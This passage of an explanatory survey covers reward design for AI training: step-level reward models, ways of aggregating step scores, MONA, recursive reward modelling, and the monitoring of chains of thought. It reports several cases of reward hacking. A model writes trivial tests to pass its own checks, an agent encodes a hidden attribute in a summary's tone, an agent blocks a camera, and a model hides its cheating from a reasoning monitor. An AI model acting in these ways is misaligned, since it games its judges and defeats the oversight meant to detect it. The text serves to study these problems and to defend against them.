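- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit particular ones.
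- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and changes the weights of groups during training, in response to the model's errors.

### Who sets the ranking

In HERON's experiments, the researchers chose the rankings themselves, and the choice had a large effect. When they ranked queue length, waiting time or delay second in the traffic task, the agents did much better on that signal. Bukharin and colleagues argue that ranking signals is usually easier than setting weights, but they didn't test this with people outside the project.

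Several people may also have different rankings. Suppose three people rank the kitchen robot's objectives as follows:

- safety, speed, alternation
- speed, alternation, safety
- alternation, safety, speed

Two of the three people rank safety above speed, two rank speed above alternation, and two rank alternation above safety. Majority votes therefore produce a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

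Bukharin and colleagues also say that people typically start with the most important factor and consider the next one only if necessary. Research on choices between gambles casts doubt on this. Psychologists call a ranking with margins a lexicographic semiorder, and Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of this type. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed classic data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals' preferences form cycles. The cycles in the stool example may therefore come from HERON's rule rather than from the people it is meant to imitate. Still, people may judge a robot differently from how they choose between gambles.

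A designer can check whether a person's ranking is strict by asking how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid one step near the stool. Someone who accepts ten extra steps but not a hundred is making a trade-off, which a weight can express. Only someone who would accept any number of extra steps needs a strict ranking.

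## Judging the steps and parts of a language model's work

A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line. A model working as an agent may search the web, read files and run programs before it finishes. Outcome feedback is a judgement of the final result alone, as in most rubrics. Step-level feedback, also called process feedback, is a judgement of each line of reasoning or each action, much like the marks the kitchen robot's trainer gives each movement. A reward model that predicts these step-level judgements is called a process reward model.

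A language model's state is the question plus everything it has written so far, so a reward for a single step can depend on the order of the earlier ones. This nearly removes one of the robot's difficulties, which was that it couldn't tell which item it had delivered last. However, a language model almost never meets the same state twice, so a reward model has to generalise from other steps. It also remains unclear what a score means, how the scores should add up, and whether "bad" refers to the plan or to the way the model carried it out.

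### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Human annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

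The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a correct answer had at least one wrong step. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
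| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Human solutions show the model good steps, so Uesato and colleagues count imitation as step-level feedback. Imitation barely changed the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. But the reasoning figures are noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both human raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did.

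Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcomes, even though it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. The researchers warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

They also used the step-level model for further training. The language model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and the program kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. Each step counted as a separate episode, so the program never added up the scores. This is myopic learning, as in TAMER. The trained model had error rates of 12.9% for answers and 3.8% for reasoning. Training with the outcome reward model did about as well, at 12.7% and 3.4%.

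In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to the harder problems of the MATH dataset and collected far more feedback. People marked the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels in total. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer. In a smaller test, a similar way of choosing solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

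The resulting reward model picked from many solutions by a model based on GPT-4, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison by training smaller models on identical solutions. The large step-level model labelled these solutions in place of human annotators. Step-level feedback again gave better results at every amount of data. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. A reward model that works well for choosing may fail when another model trains against it, because training searches for whatever scores highly.

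### What a label on a step means

Unlike a trainer with two buttons, the annotators in these studies had written instructions and could take their time reading. Even so, researchers mean different things when they call a step "correct".

- For Uesato and colleagues, a step is correct only if all the steps before it are correct too.
- *BioPRM* (2026), a system that checks laboratory protocols, labels each step on its own. An early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong.
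- *VersaPRM* (2025), a reward model for several subjects, distinguishes useful steps from merely correct ones. A step that only restates earlier information is "OK" rather than "good".
- Many automated methods let a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The score is then a forecast, like an action value.

If a five-step solution has an arithmetic slip in its second step, the last three steps may still follow correctly from the wrong number. Uesato and colleagues' annotators would then label four steps incorrect, while *BioPRM*'s rule would label only the second incorrect. A forecast of the chance of reaching the correct answer would be low from the second step onwards, unless the model tends to go back and correct the slip.

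Lightman and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not labelling any steps after the first mistake. That works for a proof or a calculation, which one error can ruin. But an agent on a long computer task makes many harmless errors, such as opening the wrong page and going back, and its trainer needs to know whether it recovers well.

Judging an agent's actions is also harder in itself. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model that searches for documents before it answers, using step labels from another language model. In a sample, these labels agreed closely with a leading model's for answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), moderately for searches (0.52) and very little for the reasoning in between (0.12). The labels for reasoning steps depended on whether the steps provided useful new information, which is largely a matter of opinion. These steps made up only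 a tenth of the sample.

When a step is judged "bad", it may also be unclear whether the agent chose a poor search term or had no reason to search at all. *BioPRM* reduces this ambiguity by recording whether the main error in each wrong step is in the action, object, parameter or state. For example, someone who reads "wrong parameter" knows to keep the operation and change a setting such as the temperature.

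### Adding up the scores

A reward model for steps gives each step a score, and training needs to combine these scores into one objective. Suppose each score is the estimated probability that the step is correct.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps at 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Correct, ten steps at 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
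| Wrong, steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The same wrong solution plus five trivial steps at 0.99 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding. Adding five lines that restate the question to a wrong solution more than triples its score and puts it far above a correct three-step solution. Padding also raises an average, but not without limit. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if errors are independent. Trivial lines don't raise the product, but a long correct solution scores lower because of its length.

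An agent with tools could exploit a sum more directly by repeatedly closing and reopening a document, if the reward model scores each action as sensible. Knox and Stone found the same kind of positive circuit in people's marks, but an agent with tools has far more ways to build one.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose training on the lowest score. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, the return from step $t$ is

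$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \leq w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and the later steps get nothing. In practice, the program uses a smooth version that gives each score a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$. At $T = 0.1$, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score.

The researchers trained a reward model on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train three small Qwen2.5 models. Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 steps. One example from the run shows how this could happen. The model wrote three lines about how to approach a problem and six lines of solution, some of them wrong. The planning lines scored high and the wrong lines scored low, so the update made the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve. Repeated often enough, such updates train a model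 to describe its approach and stop before solving the problem.

Training on the lowest score was stable for over 200 training steps and needed about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Its advantage in the final results was less clear. On five maths tests, the paper reports an average of 49.3 for the larger maths model trained on step scores alone and 48.3 for the one trained on final answers, but the five scores it lists for the model trained on step scores also average 48.3. Training on step scores for every problem and checked answers for a tenth of them brought the average to 53.3, mostly because the score on one test rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

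Using the lowest step score delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. After 270 training steps, the model trained on step scores alone had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so a polite phrase can score well because it contains no mistake, even if no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw such replies in every run that relied on step scores alone. Also using checked answers for some of the problems largely prevented them.

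Another run used checked answers and doubled the weight on the step scores, but training still collapsed within five updates, after the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted these solutions, and the reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

Using the lowest step score for the whole task also discards information that matters outside maths. A kitchen robot that passes the stool once would score no worse for passing it ten times, if each pass gets the same bad score. An agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it still gets the mistake's score for the whole task.

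### Scoring progress

Another way to stop padding is to change what the score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should be the change it makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer. If $Q(s_h, a_h)$ is that chance after step $a_h$, its progress is

$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

A line that restates the question doesn't change the chance of reaching a correct answer, so its reward is 0. The formula for this reward is the advantage of a reasoning step, and COACH interprets a trainer's feedback as the advantage of a robot's movement.

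It also helps a program that explores several partial solutions at once. In one of the paper's examples, a step from a promising start lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a poor start raises it by 0.20. A program that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest chance of success drops the second solution, although its last step was much better.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If it is the model in training, progress adds nothing to ordinary training on final answers, because the algorithm already computes this advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different model, called the prover. Every step's progress is about 0 if the prover always succeeds, because it can recover from any mistake, or if it always fails.

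Suppose the model in training succeeds 10% of the time before a step and 20% after it. Its own measure of progress is 0.10. A prover that gets $K$ attempts and needs only one success has a chance of $1 - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance of a single attempt:

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 0.25 |
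| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Provers allowed a few attempts worked best in the experiments, and some provers weaker than the model being trained also helped. Compared with training with an outcome reward model, training with both progress scores and final answers needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples and gave more than 6% higher accuracy. Earlier automated step scores had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

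The update credits each step with its own progress and the expected final result, but not with the progress of later steps. If it added up the progress of all the steps, the intermediate terms would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the final result minus the chance of success at the start. The method therefore accounts for a step's later effects only through the final answer, which a program can check, and treats the step scores myopically.

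### Why step-level models haven't taken over

Cheng and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the company's reasoning model, gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing what the designers intended, and retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking several answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in its large-scale training.

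These reasons are weaker where a program can check each step. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logical argument into a separate claim and checks it with Z3, a theorem prover, so nobody has to label the steps. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes another development, reward models that write a critique along with the score. Cheng and colleagues hoped that such models would recognise an empty reply or endless repetition.

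When an agent uses tools, it is rarely clear whether an action is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that researchers have to estimate this from how the task turns out. The paper also argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed just like a learned judge of answers. It proposes replacing the judge with programmed checks on each component's inputs and outputs. Such a check can confirm that a search returned a list of flights, but it probably can't determine whether searching for flights was a good idea.

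### MONA: approval by a judge with foresight

Step-level feedback doesn't stop an agent from planning across steps to exploit its judges. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method against this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is a judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward counts towards the action. The agent gets its foresight from the judge, much as a TAMER agent relies on a trainer who looks ahead.

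In the main experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that should pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, though not for how much they cover, and the program's score depends on how many tests it passes. The scores might look like this:

| The agent's tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
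| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores and favours trivial tests. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8 at the first step and favours thorough ones. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them, such as one that always returns the same value. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on good tests that the researchers held back. Both agents received the same feedback, so the difference came from whether later scores counted towards earlier steps. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

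The other experiments tested different ways of exploiting a judge:

- An agent summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
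- On a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. With a long planning horizon, it blocked the camera with one box and scored with two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original team's data for a neural-network version: 91.5% of the ordinary agent's episodes exploited the camera, and none of the MONA agent's did.

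### What MONA costs, and what it leaves open

A MONA agent can't learn a good plan that its judge fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human judge would have disapproved of it. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and detectable. They developed it for later systems whose plans people may be unable to follow.

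The judge must also ignore how a step actually turns out. When the researchers replaced the judge of the loan summaries with the result of a frozen copy's decision, the agent again learned to hide the nationality, because doing so improved that decision. This rules out the step labels that are easiest to collect, which come from finishing the task and checking the answer. Setlur and colleagues' progress scores are an example. Such labels do little harm in maths, where a wrong answer can't easily pass for a right one, but they could bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve when an agent's results are hard to check.

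Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, questioned whether the method itself explained the programming result. If the judge scored only the correctness of the tests, trivial tests would score as high as thorough ones, and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner replied that the judge probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, as a person would, but said the team hadn't tried a judge that looked only at correctness. MONA therefore depends on the judge rating preparation for an exploit at least slightly below honest work. Lindner expects that judges usually will, because such preparation tends to look odd.

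Filan also put to him Richard Ngo's argument that an agent can learn to mislead a judge who evaluates a step by imagining how the task will continue. For example, an AI writing a book could open with a paragraph that makes the judge expect a bestseller, when the book will turn out to be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues concede in their analysis that the agent still has an incentive to influence the judge within a step.

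Exploits that take only one step are still possible. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected result, though a penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can spot and fix such tricks more easily than multi-step plans, and they recommend making steps no larger than a judge can evaluate accurately.

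A practical judge will also be less reliable than the one in the grid experiment, which knew exactly how good each action was. Heath replaced that exact judge with models that learned to predict good and bad outcomes. The best run had no exploits, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the exact judge. These pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiment had about a million. An agent that has hardly learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence about how safe learned judges would be.

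### When the work is too long to judge

Even a judge with foresight has to understand the task. Nobody can judge every action of an agent that works for weeks, and reading the result may also take too long. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for such cases. People first train agents on tasks that they can judge unaided. These agents then help people judge the work of the next agent, which can in turn help them judge work on a harder task.

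For example, someone who trains an agent to write a novel could have helper agents summarise the plot, check it for contradictions and assess the prose. Each helper has a narrower task than the novelist, and a person can train it with a reward model based on their own judgements. The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, and that the helpers' tasks are easier still. A flaw in a helper can distort the judgements used to train the next agent.

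Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a related idea at OpenAI. Their model, based on GPT-3, worked as follows:

1. A program divided a book into passages, and the model summarised each one.
2. The program joined neighbouring summaries, and the model summarised those.
3. This continued until one summary of the book remained.

People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries of the same passage or group of earlier summaries. The researchers trained the model first on the examples and then to score well on a reward model fitted to the comparisons. The judges didn't have to read the book. If a 100,000-word book is split into 1,000-word passages and each summary is a tenth as long as its source, the model writes 100 summaries of passages, 10 summaries of those summaries, and one final summary. A person can judge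 any of these 111 summaries by reading about 1,100 words.

For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. About 15% of the model's summaries got a 5 and about 5% got a 6, which was roughly the average for summaries written by people. Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse than a person's. They often listed events without connecting them into a story.

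Judging each part of a book summary can't fully prevent important details from being lost. If each level of summarizing keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three levels only 73% of the time. A judge at the second level sees the first-level summaries but not the passages, so they can't notice a wrong name or a missing clue. A judge of a passage from chapter 2 doesn't know that the locked drawer it mentions explains the murder in chapter 30. The final summary can therefore leave out the point of the book even if both judges do their work perfectly.

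Yan and Lipton's theory assumes that every subtask has a known goal. When summarising a book, however, what belongs in the summary of chapter 2 depends on chapter 30. The model received summaries of earlier text as context, but not of later text.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model to help human reviewers by criticising computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This supports the first stage of recursive reward modelling, but the study didn't test whether the benefit lasts when such helpers train further helpers and errors could accumulate.

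### Rewards for visible reasoning

One reason to judge a model's reasoning steps is to let people follow how it reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues hoped this would help reveal deceptive strategies. A newer objection is that scoring the reasoning may make it less informative, because the model learns to write what its judge scores highly.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before an answer) that it would do so. When they penalised such thoughts during training, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

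The loan experiment may not show the same effect, because the monitor may not have caused the agent to hide the nationality. The ordinary agent hid it when the monitor penalised any mention of it, but it also hid it in the tone during a run in which Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions instead of penalising them. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

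OpenAI said in September 2026 that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning don't see the chain of thought. This protects the reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing, but it rules out step-level feedback on that reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues found reduced faulty steps. A possible compromise is to leave the model's reasoning unscored and then have the model write out each step for a judge, who scores only that version. The private reasoning could still reveal a plan to mislead the judge, as long as nobody trains on it. But the same network writes both texts, so habits from the scored text might carry over into the unscored reasoning.
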